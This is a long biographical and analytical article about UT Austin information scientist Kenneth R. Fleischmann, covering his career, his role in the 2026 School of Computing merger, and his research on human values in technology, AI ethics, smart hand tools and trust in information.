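# Kenneth R. Fleischmann: his career and his work on human values in technology

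## Training, posts and honours

Kenneth R. Fleischmann is an information scientist at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) who studies how human values enter the design and use of information technology. He chairs the university's Department of Information, part of a School of Computing that UT Austin created in 2026. He is also the founding chair of Good Systems, the university's research programme on ethical AI, and the founding editor-in-chief of the *ACM Journal on Responsible Computing*.

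"Human values" here means what people consider important in life, such as freedom, wealth or privacy. The term is broader than ethics, because many people value wealth without thinking of it as a moral principle. Values enter technology through ordinary design decisions. For example, a programmer who makes an app record its users' location by default has put something else, perhaps convenience or advertising revenue, ahead of privacy, even if nobody at the company discussed it.

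Value-sensitive design takes account of human values throughout the process of designing technology. One case in *Value Sensitive Design*, a paper that sets out the approach, is a simulation of land use, transport and the environment that its makers intended for public debate on major planning decisions. Such software has to be fair and accountable and support the democratic process. It also has to serve people who want different things from the same land, such as environmental sustainability, room for businesses to expand, or walkable streets.

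### Training

Fleischmann graduated summa cum laude from Case Western Reserve University in 1999 with a B.A. in computer science and anthropology. He then earned an M.S. (2002) and a Ph.D. (2004) in science and technology studies (STS) at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York. These dates come from *Ken Fleischmann*, his current staff profile at the UT Austin School of Information.

STS is the academic field that studies how science, technology and society shape each other. Many of its researchers use anthropologists' methods, spending time in a laboratory or a software company to watch, ask questions and work out what the people there take for granted. STS was therefore a natural next step for someone with Fleischmann's two undergraduate subjects, especially if the second was specifically medical anthropology, as stated in Florida State University's *New Faculty Announcement*.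 His dissertation, on software that simulates the dissection of frogs and human bodies, drew on both subjects.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, paid for much of Fleischmann's graduate training through a graduate fellowship and a dissertation grant. Before finishing his doctorate, he taught courses as different as "Medicine and Society" and "Product Design and Innovation Studio V".

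### Florida State, Maryland and Texas

In August 2004 Fleischmann joined Florida State University's School of Information Studies, an iSchool (a university school or department of information, often one that has grown out of a library school). The university welcomed his "hybrid sociotechnical background", but he was an outsider, with no degree in the field he was about to teach. By May 2005 he was an assistant professor there, according to the author's note in his *Virtual dissection and physical collaboration* (2005).

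He later wrote about this change of field when he stood for election as a member-at-large of the Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T), the main learned society for information researchers. In his candidate statement, ASIS&T's *Ken Fleischmann*, he called the association his "adoptive academic home" and traced this to its 2005 annual meeting, which he attended as a junior academic. He also acknowledged that when an iSchool hires someone from another discipline, like him, there is one job fewer for people trained at iSchools. Having taught such students, he wrote, he was "acutely aware" of the balance. He thought the association should grow enough to make room for both groups.

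His jobs over the next few years are harder to date. The bibliographic database CSAuthors, in its entry *Kenneth R. Fleischmann*, lists three former employers without dates: the University of Maryland's College of Information Studies, Drexel University's College of Information Science and Technology in Philadelphia, and Florida State. The list seems to run from most recent to earliest, which would put Drexel between Florida State and Maryland, somewhere in the second half of the 2000s. The evidence for Drexel is weak, because neither his UT Austin profiles nor his ASIS&T statement mentions it.

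Fleischmann's post at Maryland is better documented. *Computational Modeling and Human Values*, a January 2011 conference paper by Fleischmann, Wallace and Grimes, lists his institution as the University of Maryland, College Park. By the time his book *Information and Human Values* came out in 2013, he was an associate professor in UT Austin's School of Information, so he moved to Texas between the two publications. The exact start and end dates of the Maryland post are unclear, as is the end date of the one in Florida.

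Fleischmann had a good record of raising research money when he arrived in Texas. The author's note to the 2013 book credits him with nine NSF grants and fellowships, plus funding from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Microsoft, Cisco, Micron and the non-profit research company MITRE have since funded him too.

UT Austin's *Ken Fleischmann, Ph.D*, an undated profile from his years as associate professor, lists his fields as computational social science, STS, information ethics, value-sensitive design, and information and human values. His current profile lists the ethics of AI, human-centred AI, human-computer interaction, social informatics and value-sensitive design. Only value-sensitive design is on both lists, partly because his subjects changed and partly because their labels did. In his ASIS&T statement,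 he dated his work on the ethics of AI back to a 2005 article on transparency, whose title uses the word "models" rather than "AI".

By 2020 he was a full professor and had taken on the first of several administrative jobs. PITUN2020's *Kenneth Fleischmann*, a speaker's page for a meeting on public interest technology, listed him as founding director of undergraduate studies for the iSchool's new B.A. and B.S. in informatics. Until then the iSchool had taught graduate students. The informatics degree, which opened in 2021, covers people, information and technology together, with concentrations including health informatics and user experience design. Fleischmann has taught its course "Ethical Foundations for Informatics" every spring from 2023 to 2026, and a graduate seminar on the ethics of AI every autumn from 2022 to 2025. At some point he also chaired the committee that oversees the master's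 degree in information security and privacy, according to a second profile by the UT Austin School of Information, also titled *Ken Fleischmann*.

In September 2025 Fleischmann became interim associate dean for research and took on the directorship of the Ph.D. programme. He succeeded James Howison in the research post when Howison replaced R. David Lankes as associate dean for academic affairs. In the UT Austin School of Information's *Profs. Howison, Fleischmann Assume New Roles on iSchool Leadership Team* (2025), Howison said that people in many parts of the campus already knew Fleischmann through Good Systems, and that this had helped him build contacts for the iSchool's researchers.

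### The School of Computing

He held the research post for about four months. On 1 February 2026 he succeeded Soo Young Rieh, whose term as interim dean had ended, at the head of a school with nearly 800 students. His title was "chair designate and interim dean". The UT Austin School of Information (2026) explained that this reflected the university's proposal, then before the University of Texas System's Board of Regents, to join the iSchool to its departments of computer science and of statistics and data sciences. The iSchool would therefore probably soon stop having a dean.

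The regents approved the plan on 19 February. The iSchool, independent since 1948, became a department with a chair in a School of Computing within the College of Natural Sciences. Peter Stone, the chair of computer science, coordinated the preparations, working with Fleischmann and with James Scott, the chair of statistics and data sciences. UT Austin News' *UT Launches New School of Computing* made the official case for the school mostly in terms of size and the economy. The school would recruit for 50 faculty positions, admit more students to computing-related majors, open computing and AI courses to undergraduates in every discipline, and supply the workforce with graduates.

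Fleischmann made a different argument to The Daily Texan, the university's student newspaper, saying that his field needed more prominence and closer ties with computer science and statistics. "We need to tear down those walls," he said. He argued that people have to think about a technology's effects on society while they are building it, because afterwards is too late. This applies the premise of value-sensitive design to how a university is organized. If the people who study the effects of software work in a different school from the people who write it, they will tend to see the software only once it is finished.

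Fleischmann also had to persuade the iSchool's own students, staff and alumni. In *New Opportunities in the School of Computing*, an open letter from the day of the regents' vote, he told them that the university had committed to keeping every existing degree and credential, and to hiring in the iSchool as well as elsewhere in the new school (Fleischmann, 2026). He also described what an information school brings to such a merger. Libraries have long worked from the needs of the people who use them, and this approach carries over to the design of user interfaces. Archivists know how to establish where a record came from and whether anyone has altered it, a skill data scientists also need. He reported that his new colleagues appreciated these contributions.

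The Daily Texan mentioned fears about the changes but quoted nobody who held them. It reported only Fleischmann's reply, that change is hard but essential and that he expected this change to be wholly beneficial. He said most things about the new school were still undecided, including tuition and which new programmes it would offer. The future of the iSchool's building, two blocks south of the main campus, was also uncertain, because the university had expressed interest in moving all of the school's faculty and staff onto the main campus.

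The worry with a merger like this is that a small, human-centred field will lose influence once it shares a school with computer science. The promises on degrees and hiring address part of that worry, but they do not settle who will set priorities in five years. The main public advocate for the iSchool's side of the agreement was also the person the university had chosen to carry out the merger.

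The new school was due to open in autumn 2026, and Fleischmann now heads its Department of Information. The Daily Texan called it the department of informatics, and people at the university still use "iSchool" as well.

### Honours

Fleischmann holds two endowed titles, the Mary R. Boyvey Chair for Excellence and the Louis T. Yule Regents Professorship in Library and Information Science. The spring 2026 edition of UT Austin's *School of Information Faculty* lists both, while the university's 2024–25 list has him as a professor with neither. UT Austin News' *Eric T. Meyer Appointed Dean of UT Austin's School of Information* (2018) records that an earlier dean of the iSchool received the same two titles on his appointment. The titles therefore seem more likely to come with leading the school than to reward a particular piece of research.

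His other honours, as the UT Austin School of Information lists them, are these:

| Awarding body or scheme | Honour | Year |
|---|---|---|
| iConference | Best Paper Award | 2012 |
| iConference | Best short research paper | 2021 |
| iConference | Lee Dirks Award, for the best paper | 2022 |
| ASIS&T | Distinguished Member, in the inaugural class | 2021 |
| ASIS&T, SIG-USE | Best conference paper on information behaviour | 2012 and 2022 |
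| ASIS&T, SIG-SI | Best paper in social informatics | 2018 |
| ASIS&T, SIG-AI | Best paper | 2023 |
| Civic Futures Award | "Designing for the 100%" | 2019 |
| MetroLab | Innovation of the Month | July 2020 and October 2021 |
| UT Austin | Cale McDowell Award, for innovation in undergraduate studies | 2023 |

The iConference is the annual research conference of the world's iSchools. A SIG is a special interest group, a section of ASIS&T with its own programme and prizes. SIG-USE covers how people look for and use information, SIG-SI covers social informatics, and SIG-AI covers artificial intelligence. The MetroLab network pairs American local governments with universities. UT Austin gives the Cale McDowell Award for undergraduate teaching, which fits his work on the informatics degree. The Distinguished Member title is the only honour here that his own discipline gave him for his career rather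 than for a single paper or project. He received it sixteen years after the meeting he first attended as a stranger.

The profile does not show which papers won the prizes, but his publication list suggests the likely winners. The database page *Kenneth R. Fleischmann* lists only one of his papers from the 2012 iConference, a content analysis of tweets by homeless people, so that paper probably won that year. However, the database counts "at least" 109 papers by him, so it may have missed another from the conference. By the same reasoning, the Lee Dirks Award of 2022 probably went to "A Brief Typology of Time", a study of how services for homeless people organise time.

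For each of the SIG-USE awards, elimination still leaves two candidates among his papers at the ASIS&T annual meeting. For 2012, one is on a public controversy known as "homeless hotspots" and the other is on young people who remix stories online. For 2022, one is on how social service providers share information and the other is on what welders need to know.

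## Interviews and observation: from dissection software to AI auditors

In his field studies, Fleischmann asks the people who make or use a technology what they are trying to do with it, and he watches them at work where he can. This works well for finding out what people take for granted, because nobody can write a survey question about an assumption they have not noticed. However, it does not reliably show how common a view is, since interviewees are usually few and have chosen to take part. Fleischmann began with school software, moved on to computational models (computer programs that represent part of the world to predict or explain it), and now mostly studies AI.

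### Dissection software

Fleischmann's dissertation on dissection software covered frogs in middle and high school biology and human bodies in medical school gross anatomy. He did 61 semi-structured interviews with designers, teachers and students, starting from a list of topics but following up on whatever they raised. He also spent 105 hours observing in design laboratories, at conferences and in classrooms, and worked through 20 of the programs himself. This let him compare what the designers had intended with what a class did.

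Fleischmann called the meeting point between design and use the "design-use interface", and in a 2006 paper he proposed studying it through "boundary objects with agency". In STS, a boundary object is something that several groups recognise as the same thing but use in different ways, which lets them cooperate without agreeing on its purpose. A frog-dissection program, for example, might be a product to a software company, a week's lessons to a teacher, and a way of sparing frogs to an animal advocate. Fleischmann had published a paper on dissection software and animal advocacy in 2003. "Agency" here means the capacity to affect what people do. A speed bump has agency in this sense because drivers slow down for it.

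A researcher should follow one program from its designers to its users and look for what each group changes in the other's behaviour. This advice does not depend on the claim that software has agency. That claim is open to objection because software has no intentions, and talk of its agency can hide the people who made the decisions.

The clearest example is in his 2005 article for the online journal *First Monday*. Students usually dissect in teams of two to six and can divide up the work, with one cutting, another following the dissection manual and a third looking things up in the textbook. The program The Digital Frog 2 put all of this on one screen, which left little for a second student to do. It had a virtual frog, step-by-step instructions, a section on anatomy with comparisons to the human body, and a module on ecology.

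Fleischmann watched a high school biology teacher use the program for a week with six classes. The school had eighteen computers in a laboratory used mainly by another teacher, nine in a vacant classroom and six in the library. The biology teacher had to negotiate for them period by period, so some students worked alone and others in groups of two to four. In the groups, one student typically ran the program while the rest watched and wrote down what that student found.

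The teacher thought that sharing a computer slowed the students down, encouraged them to chat and misbehave, and mainly benefited whoever was at the keyboard. Yet the program came with worksheets, so one student could have run the dissection while another answered the written questions. The designers had meant the worksheets for individuals, and neither the teacher nor the students thought of using them any other way. Fleischmann attributes this to everyone's existing belief that a computer is for one person, which he says overrode what they knew about dissection as teamwork.

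Fleischmann concluded that people tend to use software as its designers intended, so single-user software can turn a group activity into a solitary one. His observations better support a narrower claim, since many of these students did share a computer but did not work as a team. He also observed one school for one week, so he could not separate the effect of the software from that of the computer shortage. A teacher trying to get six classes through a few machines might resent sharing whatever the program. He did not test a version designed for groups or measure what the students learned.

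In the medical school half of the project, Fleischmann found that simulations also mostly leave out the variation between bodies. Anatomy students visit each other's tables and see differences in fat, muscle, disease and even the position of organs. The Visible Human Project, a widely used source of anatomical images, relied on one male and one female body. Based on both cases, Fleischmann suggested that designers give each student a role, leave pauses for discussion, and include enough variation between specimens that groups have a reason to compare notes.

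### Values in computational models

Fleischmann next studied the people who build computational models, in a long collaboration with William A. Wallace, who had been a modeller for some forty years. Values get into a model through choices that data cannot settle. If a hospital wants a program to forecast how many beds it needs, someone has to decide how much worse it is to turn a patient away than to leave a bed empty. That decision depends on how the hospital weighs access to care against money, but the forecast looks like plain arithmetic to everyone who uses it.

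The NSF funded the work in two steps. The first was an exploratory study of a single laboratory. According to the grants database Grantome, the plan was to combine questionnaires, interviews, observation and focus groups. One hypothesis was that a model's success depends "partially, but not fully" on the values its makers embed in it. Almost any result would be consistent with that hypothesis, so the study is better read as exploration than as a test.

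The site was an anonymous company's research laboratory. According to Grantome's record of the follow-up grant, the researchers found that some values were embedded in the models, while others belonged to the context in which people built and used them. They also found that the organisation's culture strongly influenced the modelling process, and that values helped to determine whether the finished model succeeded as a product. The follow-up grant, of $61,417, was to extend the study to an academic and a government laboratory, with three visits to each over a year. It went to Florida State for a budget period from March to June 2007, which suggests that Fleischmann was still based there that spring.

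When Fleischmann and Wallace asked modellers at the corporate laboratory about values in general, enough of them mentioned transparency unprompted that it became the subject of a separate article, *Ensuring Transparency in Computational Modeling* (2009), based on 14 interviews. They define a transparent model as one that everybody with a stake in it, especially its users, can clearly understand. This requires modellers to know what assumptions they have built in and to tell the users about them.

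The article groups the modellers' reasons under three headings. The political reason is about who has power over a decision. Users answer for the decisions they make with a model, so if they cannot follow the model, they are responsible for decisions they do not control. One modeller had refused to turn a manual process into a "black box", a system whose workings users cannot see, explaining, "I don't like taking things away from people who know what they're doing."

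The economic reason was partly to keep customers, who are more likely to accept a decision if the company can explain it. One modeller also said that colleagues who negotiate deals on commission want a complete black box, because then only they know the constraints and can profit from them. But the company wants the right price, and a model that others can inspect makes it harder for one person to work against the company's interests. The legal reason was that some users had to be able to justify their decisions in court.

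Fleischmann and Wallace then traced how a modeller can make a model transparent, using five stages of modelling that an earlier researcher, Thomas Willemain, had set out:

| Stage | What the modeller does | Where transparency comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Problem context | Defines the problem | The modeller makes transparency a goal from the start |
| Model structure | Chooses the type of model | Some types are easier to explain than others |
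| Model realisation | Builds it in software | Users need the logic, but not every line of code |
| Model assessment | Checks that it works | Users who know its limits can help to judge it |
| Model implementation | Puts it to use | Users can explain its results to the people affected |

The choice at the second stage matters most because it limits what is possible later. One modeller liked Bayesian models, which combine data with experts' prior judgements, and called them a "nice white box". Another used an easily explained model as the main one and built an opaque model only to check its results. This works well when both kinds of model perform about equally well, but helps much less when the opaque one is clearly better. The article does not specify how much accuracy a modeller should give up to make a model understandable.

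The authors warn that 14 volunteers in one laboratory do not represent modellers in general. The evidence also comes only from modellers, so their reports that users want to understand a model, or that openness made users like a project more, were not checked with users.

By 2010 Fleischmann and Wallace had interviews from all three laboratories. In *Value Conflicts in Computational Modeling* (2010), they identified three conflicts that affect the work of building a model: timeliness against completeness, innovation against reliability, and honesty against obedience. The last is more serious than the first, since a modeller whose manager dislikes a result may have to choose between reporting it and doing as told. They also found that conflicts between groups affect how well the finished model does. Modellers can disagree with their own organisation or with the clients who commission a model,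 and clients can disagree with the people who have to use it. These conflicts make the advice to build in "human values" harder to follow, because somebody has to decide which group's values to build in.

A year later, Fleischmann and colleagues published their main comparison of the laboratories. They used surveys and interviews to study how modellers rated their own values and how often particular values came up in their organisations. They found statistically significant differences between the laboratories. Researchers in the academic laboratory valued creativity more than those in the other two did, and valued conformity-related values less.

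The study had only one laboratory of each type, so it cannot show that universities make people creative or that companies make them conform. Other differences between the three laboratories, such as their size, their managers or the problems they worked on, could have produced the same pattern. People may also choose employers that suit the values they already have. The paper states that generalising about types of organisation would take more sites. The result does show that modellers' values can differ measurably from one workplace to another, so a professional code of ethics may apply to people with quite different habits in each.

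### Who does the work of AI ethics

In later studies, Fleischmann asked a similar question about AI. *Locating the work of artificial intelligence ethics* (Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that AI systems depend on so much data and such complex algorithms that their ethical, legal and policy implications are hard to foresee. It examines who does the work of AI ethics and how. Stephen Slota and his co-authors, among them the public policy scholar Sherri Greenberg, interviewed 26 people in AI research, law and policy.

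One of Slota and colleagues' main findings was that personal values and professional commitments shape the work, which is close to what Fleischmann and Wallace had found among modellers. If a lawyer and a machine learning researcher each do AI ethics in the way their profession has taught them, some problems may be nobody's responsibility. A related paper of Fleischmann's from the same year is titled "Many hands make many fingers to point". There were too few interviews to compare the professions, since an even split would give about nine people in each. The interviewees were also describing their own work, and Slota and colleagues would have needed observation, as in the frog study, to check those descriptions against practice.

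The AI section of ASIS&T unanimously chose the paper as the best of 2022, according to ASIS&T's *AI SIG Best Paper of 2022*. This is probably the award that Fleischmann's profile lists under 2023.

AI auditors check AI systems against technical, legal or ethical standards. Fleischmann and Tina Lassiter, a doctoral student at the iSchool, studied auditors' views on trust in a 2024 paper. *Kenneth R. Fleischmann* lists it under a title that begins "'Something Fast and Cheap' or 'A Core Element of Building Trust'?" The two phrases describe very different reasons a company might want an audit: to get a certificate with as little trouble as possible, or to find out whether people have good reason to rely on its system.

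Research by others suggests why a company might be tempted to choose a cheap audit. Schiff and colleagues drew on 34 interviews in seven countries for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024). They found that audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, the principles best suited to technical treatment, and neglected others. Auditors were short of staff and money, and often could not tell what regulations and standards required of them. Such vague rules give a company a lot of freedom to decide how thorough an audit to pay for.

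Auditors know better than anyone what happens in an audit, but they are less reliable sources on whether audits create trust, because they make their living from auditing. To find out whether an audit increases the public's trust in a system, or whether that increase is justified, researchers would also have to study the public and the audited systems.

### Smart hand tools

Fleischmann leads the smart hand tools project and is on its design team, whereas in the frog study he observed other people's designs. UT Austin's *Smart Hand Tools* describes the aim as adding sensors and AI to tools to give workers feedback as they work, rather than automating the work. His collaborators include Greenberg and the mechanical engineer Raul Longoria, and Good Systems, Microsoft and MITRE have funded the project.

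The social scientists on the team interview workers, and the engineers use the results to build prototypes. *Works for Me* (Collier, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two prototypes from the collaboration with the City of Austin and Austin Community College. One is a rotary power tool with AI, and the other is a welding simulator that uses augmented reality, which overlays computer images on a view of the real world.

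The simulator runs on a student's phone, whereas industrial simulators can cost more than $50,000. Troy DeFrates, a former welding instructor at the college, told UT Austin's *Where Sparks Fly* (2023) that students often ask how they can practise at home. He also said the simulator cannot teach some skills, such as finishing a weld without flinching after being splashed by white-hot metal. Chelsea Collier, then a doctoral student on the project, described its approach as designing "with, not for, the user" and said it was not about surveillance.

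The obvious danger is surveillance, since managers could use data from a drill that helps workers improve to identify who is slow. Collier, Lassiter and colleagues (2024) note in *AI as an Emancipatory Technology* that new technology has often increased employers' control over skilled trade workers. They suggest that smart tools could do the opposite if workers pooled their data in cooperatives. However, they interviewed supervisors of trade workers employed by a city government. Supervisors can explain how a workplace runs, but they are an odd choice of interviewees for a study of how to free workers from their employers' control.

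Later studies examined workers' views. UT Austin's *Making Smart Tools Work for Everyone* lists two papers from 2025 with Chelsea McCullough as first author and Fleischmann and Greenberg among her co-authors. One, on union apprentices, takes its title from a remark, "AI Is Not Gonna Take Our Jobs". According to a summary by Fleischmann, Greenberg and colleagues in the poster *Data sensors for safety, but not surveillance*, the apprentices were not worried that AI would replace them and thought that smart tools could make work safer, but they were wary of being watched at work and wanted a say in the design. The poster also reports a newer study, for which the team surveyed 36 unionised trade workers and interviewed 18.

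None of the workers in the survey disagreed that workers should have a say in how technology is used in their work, or that they should control who can see data about it. The survey also asked with whom they would be comfortable sharing tool data, even in anonymous form. Top management, their direct supervisor, their co-workers and their union representative were each chosen by no more than 14 of the 36 workers. The low figure for union representatives is striking because the team had found its participants through the unions.

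The workers did see uses for the data. One told Fleischmann and colleagues that information from many people would help train others properly, and another wanted real-time figures to do better on the next try. A third called it "a dangerous game" because if two building sites had the same tools and one recorded three times the numbers of the other, the comparison could lead to a confrontation. Anonymity would not prevent that, because the figures would still identify the site.

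These concerns changed the physical design. The team had first planned to build the AI into the tool. But employers usually supply the tools, as Fleischmann explained in UT Austin's *We Chose the Right Problem* (2026), so they would normally own a built-in sensor too. He compared this with logistics companies that issue workers with smartphones and then track the length of their bathroom breaks. The team instead chose an attachment that a worker can own, attach to the employer's tool and remove. The current prototype is a sensor unit that works with several tools. On a drill, for example, it records the electric current over time, which the engineers can use to map how the tool is performing.

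The new survey supports this decision, but the team had already chosen a removable unit before asking workers about it. The sample was also small and entirely unionised, and workers without a union might have more to fear from an employer or less power to object. Those surveyed were judging a tool they had not yet used, and the team plans to have workers try later versions. Even if workers own the device, an employer could still make using it a condition of the job, or ask to see the data before deciding on a promotion. Preventing that would take a contract or a law.

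## Measuring values in text and explaining trust

Interviews are slow, and powerful people seldom have time for them. The usual alternative is a survey in which people rank or rate values from a list, but people may not know their values or may not report them truthfully, and a senator has little reason to respond. At the University of Maryland, Fleischmann therefore began looking for values in documents that such people had already written. He used content analysis, in which readers or software label passages of text by fixed categories and count the labels.

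### One list from twelve

To label values in text, a researcher needs a value inventory, a list of human values that can also be used to survey people. *Developing a Meta-Inventory of Human Values* (Cheng and Fleischmann, 2010) compared 12 inventories, published between 1962 and 2006 for purposes as different as studying managers, consumers and workplace spirituality. They ranged in length from four values to 66. One of the best known, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, has 56 values in ten groups. Fleischmann and his doctoral student An-Shou Cheng wanted to create a single "meta-inventory" that other researchers could adapt.

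They began by comparing seven earlier definitions of values and settled on "guiding principles of what people consider important in life". The second half of that wording comes from value-sensitive design. The definition ruled out some entries, such as "employees" and "customers" in a questionnaire for managers, because they are groups of people, not principles.

Next they merged entries that meant roughly the same thing, so that "autonomy", "liberalism" and "choosing own goals" all became freedom. This left 48 concepts. As a rule of thumb, they kept a concept only if it appeared in at least five of the 12 inventories, and 16 did:

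| Inventories containing it | Values |
|---|---|
| 9 | Freedom, helpfulness |
| 8 | Accomplishment, honesty, self-respect |
| 6 | Broad-mindedness, creativity, equality, intelligence, responsibility, social order, wealth |
| 5 | Competence, justice, security, spirituality |

The 32 rejected concepts include privacy, trust, power and health. Only two of the 12 inventories included privacy, but its absence is awkward for a list meant partly for technology researchers. The rule measures how often earlier researchers chose a value, and they did not choose independently. The consumer inventory, for example, borrowed from an older psychological one, so the rule in effect counted some values twice.

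The merging also depended on judgement. Cheng and Fleischmann filed "informed consent" under honesty, though someone else might have chosen freedom. When Cheng (2012) sorted the same 12 inventories again for a doctoral dissertation, *Values in the Net Neutrality Debate*, the result was 44 concepts instead of 48, although 16 again passed the test. The list still works as a starting point, which is how Cheng and Fleischmann presented it. They advised researchers to try it on real texts, merge the values that labellers confused and drop those that rarely came up.

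### The net neutrality hearings

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Supporters feared that without a rule, providers would slow down or charge extra for some content. Opponents said a rule would discourage investment in networks. In *The Role of Innovation and Wealth in the Net Neutrality Debate*, Cheng, Fleischmann and colleagues (2012) analysed 28 written testimonies from a 2006 US Senate hearing and a 2008 Federal Communications Commission (FCC) hearing. Fourteen witnesses supported net neutrality, 12 opposed it and two were neutral.

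A labeller read each of the 2,294 sentences in context and marked every value it expressed or implied, if any. After finishing each testimony, the labeller recorded which side it took.

In a pilot, the team had used Schwartz's 56 values as categories, but only 17 appeared more than once in both independent labellers' work, and the labellers agreed substantially on only two. Schwartz had designed his list for people to rate themselves, and differences between values such as "creativity" and "a varied life" are hard to spot in someone else's testimony about broadband. The team dropped, merged and reworded categories until ten remained: wealth, power, innovation, independence, effectiveness, importance, nature, law and order, personal welfare and human welfare.

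A second person labelled some of the testimonies to check whether the new categories worked. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.77 for wealth, 0.69 for independence and 0.60 for innovation, but only 0.32 for effectiveness, the most frequent label. According to the 2012 article, the second labeller covered 1,279 sentences. Cheng's dissertation gives the same scores for a sample of just 226, so the scores may be based on much less text than the article implies.

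Supporters and opponents differed by a statistically significant margin in how often they invoked innovation and wealth. The median supporter invoked innovation in 9.5 sentences and the median opponent in 1.5. The median supporter invoked wealth in 13 sentences and the median opponent in 28. Vinton Cerf of Google, a supporter, compared the internet to an electric grid into which anyone can plug a new device. Opponents argued that providers would not build networks without the prospect of profit. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the two sides may partly have been thinking on different timescales, since innovation produces wealth later.

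The counts depend on some generous readings. The labeller marked a sentence about changes "reshaping consumers' on-line experiences" as wealth because talk of consumers implies the pursuit of possessions, but many readers would not see wealth there. Witnesses also tailor their testimony to their audience. A cable lobbyist who talks about consumer welfare gets the same label whether they care about it or have learned that commissioners do.

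Cheng's dissertation is a better test of the finding, because it covers 102 testimonies from Senate, House and FCC hearings in 2006, 2008 and 2011. Cheng used a version of the meta-inventory that four rounds of trial labelling had cut from 16 values to six: freedom, honour, innovation, justice, social order and wealth. Cheng kept a value only if two labellers could agree on it reasonably well, and dropped equality because they kept confusing it with justice, although Cheng thought it important to a debate that is largely about equal treatment. The final list therefore favours values that are easy to recognise, which may not be the ones that matter most to the people arguing.

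Opponents still invoked wealth more often than supporters did, in 42 per cent of their sentences against 33 per cent. Both sides now invoked innovation in about 12 per cent of sentences, but in the 2008 hearings opponents did so significantly more often. Supporters more often invoked freedom (32 per cent against 19) and justice (32 against 23). The 2012 innovation result therefore probably reflects the two hearings the team happened to choose, or the earlier set of categories, while the wealth result looks more reliable.

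### Training software to do the labelling

Labelling 102 testimonies by hand takes months. Fleischmann and Cheng worked on automating the labelling with Douglas Oard, a Maryland colleague, and Emi Ishita's group at Kyushu University in Japan. *A Word-Scale Probabilistic Latent Variable Model for Detecting Human Values* (Takayama, Tomiura and colleagues, 2014) describes the resulting software.

The software infers which values each word carries. A word can carry at most two of the six values, which makes 22 possibilities. The sentence then gets every value that at least one of its words carries. If each word's values are written as a string of six zeros and ones, *x*, the sentence's values are *v* = *x*₁ OR *x*₂ OR … OR *x*ₙ. The software can also take the preceding word into account. "Idea" alone need not signal any value, but "good ideas" suggests innovation. The software starts by assuming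 that most words carry no value and that the preceding word usually makes no difference, then revises these assumptions using sentences that a person has labelled.

The team compared the software with a second human labeller on 20 testimonies, treating the first labeller's choices as correct. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the labels given were right) with recall (how many of the right labels were found). A perfect score is 1. The software scored 0.716 and the second person 0.722, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

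This does not quite mean that the software judges values as well as a person. It had trained on 82 other testimonies labelled by the first labeller, so it had learned that labeller's habits, an advantage that Takayama and colleagues acknowledge. It was also poor at identifying honour, scoring 0.162 against the second person's 0.461. Examples of honour were scarce, and a sentence can express honour even when no single word in it does. For example, the labeller saw honour in an engineer's statement about having spent years designing the internet's protocols.

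A year later the team built a simpler program whose workings people could inspect. In *Thematic Analysis of Words that Invoke Values in the Net Neutrality Debate*, Fleischmann, Takayama and colleagues (2015) call it a "values dictionary", in which each word or pair of adjacent words always gets the same values. It scored 0.711, about the same as an earlier and much more opaque program. But when two of the researchers sorted the 70 words it had tied to freedom, they put 38 in a junk category, including "edit" and "greatly". A program can evidently predict labels fairly well while relying on many words with no obvious connection to the value.

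The list of useful words for freedom includes both "deregulation" and "gatekeeper". In this debate, "deregulation" suggests freedom from government, while "gatekeeper" suggests the power of internet companies to restrict what people see, and these ideas support opposite policies. The human labellers marked positive, negative and neutral mentions of a value alike, so the software learned to do the same. It can detect that a witness talked about freedom, but not whose freedom the witness meant or whether the witness supported it.

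The group also studied topics other than net neutrality. Ishita (2018), in *Fundamental research to estimate human values in opinion texts of large collection*, reports trying the software on newspaper articles about the Fukushima nuclear disaster, which required the team to label a new set of texts by hand. The team changed how it labelled the articles in response to the results. In *Simulating Audiences*, Templeton, Fleischmann and Boyd-Graber worked on automating the analysis of the argument over Park51, a planned Islamic centre in downtown Manhattan, reasoning that policymakers need to follow public discussion as it happens.

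The meta-inventory has had a modest influence on AI research. *ValueBench* (2024), a test of the values that language models express and understand, names it as one of two inspirations for its own collection of inventories. More recent work uses Schwartz's theory instead. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests of language models, calls it the most widely used, and *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) uses an updated version with 19 values.

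### What makes people trust information

Trust was left out of the 16 values, but Fleischmann had already helped to write a theory of it. In *Trust in Digital Information* (2008), Kari Kelton, Fleischmann and Wallace noted that research on online trust mostly concerned security, reliable technology and shopping. They asked what makes somebody trust the information itself.

They found that earlier researchers had studied trust on four levels. Individual trust is a personality trait that some people have more of than others. Interpersonal trust is one person's attitude towards another. Relational trust is mutual and belongs to the relationship, while societal trust is a feature of a whole community. Most research concerns the interpersonal level, and researchers often extend this level to include trust in organisations and automated systems.

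Trust matters only when a person is uncertain, vulnerable and dependent. Suppose someone looks up online whether two medicines are safe to take together. She does not know the answer, she could be harmed if the page is wrong, and she relies on it because she cannot run the tests herself.

In the model, four groups of factors lead her from finding the page to being willing to use it. The first two are her general disposition to trust and the page's relevance to her question. A recommendation can also help, depending on the authority of whoever makes it. The last is the page's trustworthiness as she judges it. Experience feeds back into that judgement, so a page that proves right will seem more trustworthy next time.

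Kelton and colleagues divide trustworthiness into four parts:

- **Accuracy:** the information is free from error. The model also puts believability, coverage and currency (being up to date) under this heading.
- **Objectivity:** the content is balanced.
- **Validity:** whoever produced it used sound methods, verifiable data and proper citations.
- **Stability:** the information will still be there later, and unchanged.

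The model draws on research into how people trust each other, where the corresponding qualities are competence, good intentions, ethics and predictability. The comparison is helpful but limited, because a web page has no intentions, and a reader who worries about them is worrying about its author or publisher. Kelton and colleagues allow for this by letting the criteria describe either the information or its source, but that makes it harder to tell which one a reader trusts.

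In *User Conceptions of Trustworthiness for Digital Archival Documents* (2015), Devan Ray Donaldson and Paul Conway of the University of Michigan checked one part of the model against what users said. They held three focus groups with 22 genealogists who regularly used the Washington State Digital Archives. The genealogists discussed what made a document trustworthy and then sorted cards listing possible criteria. The results supported the central place of trustworthiness in the model but raised doubts about how the model defines it.

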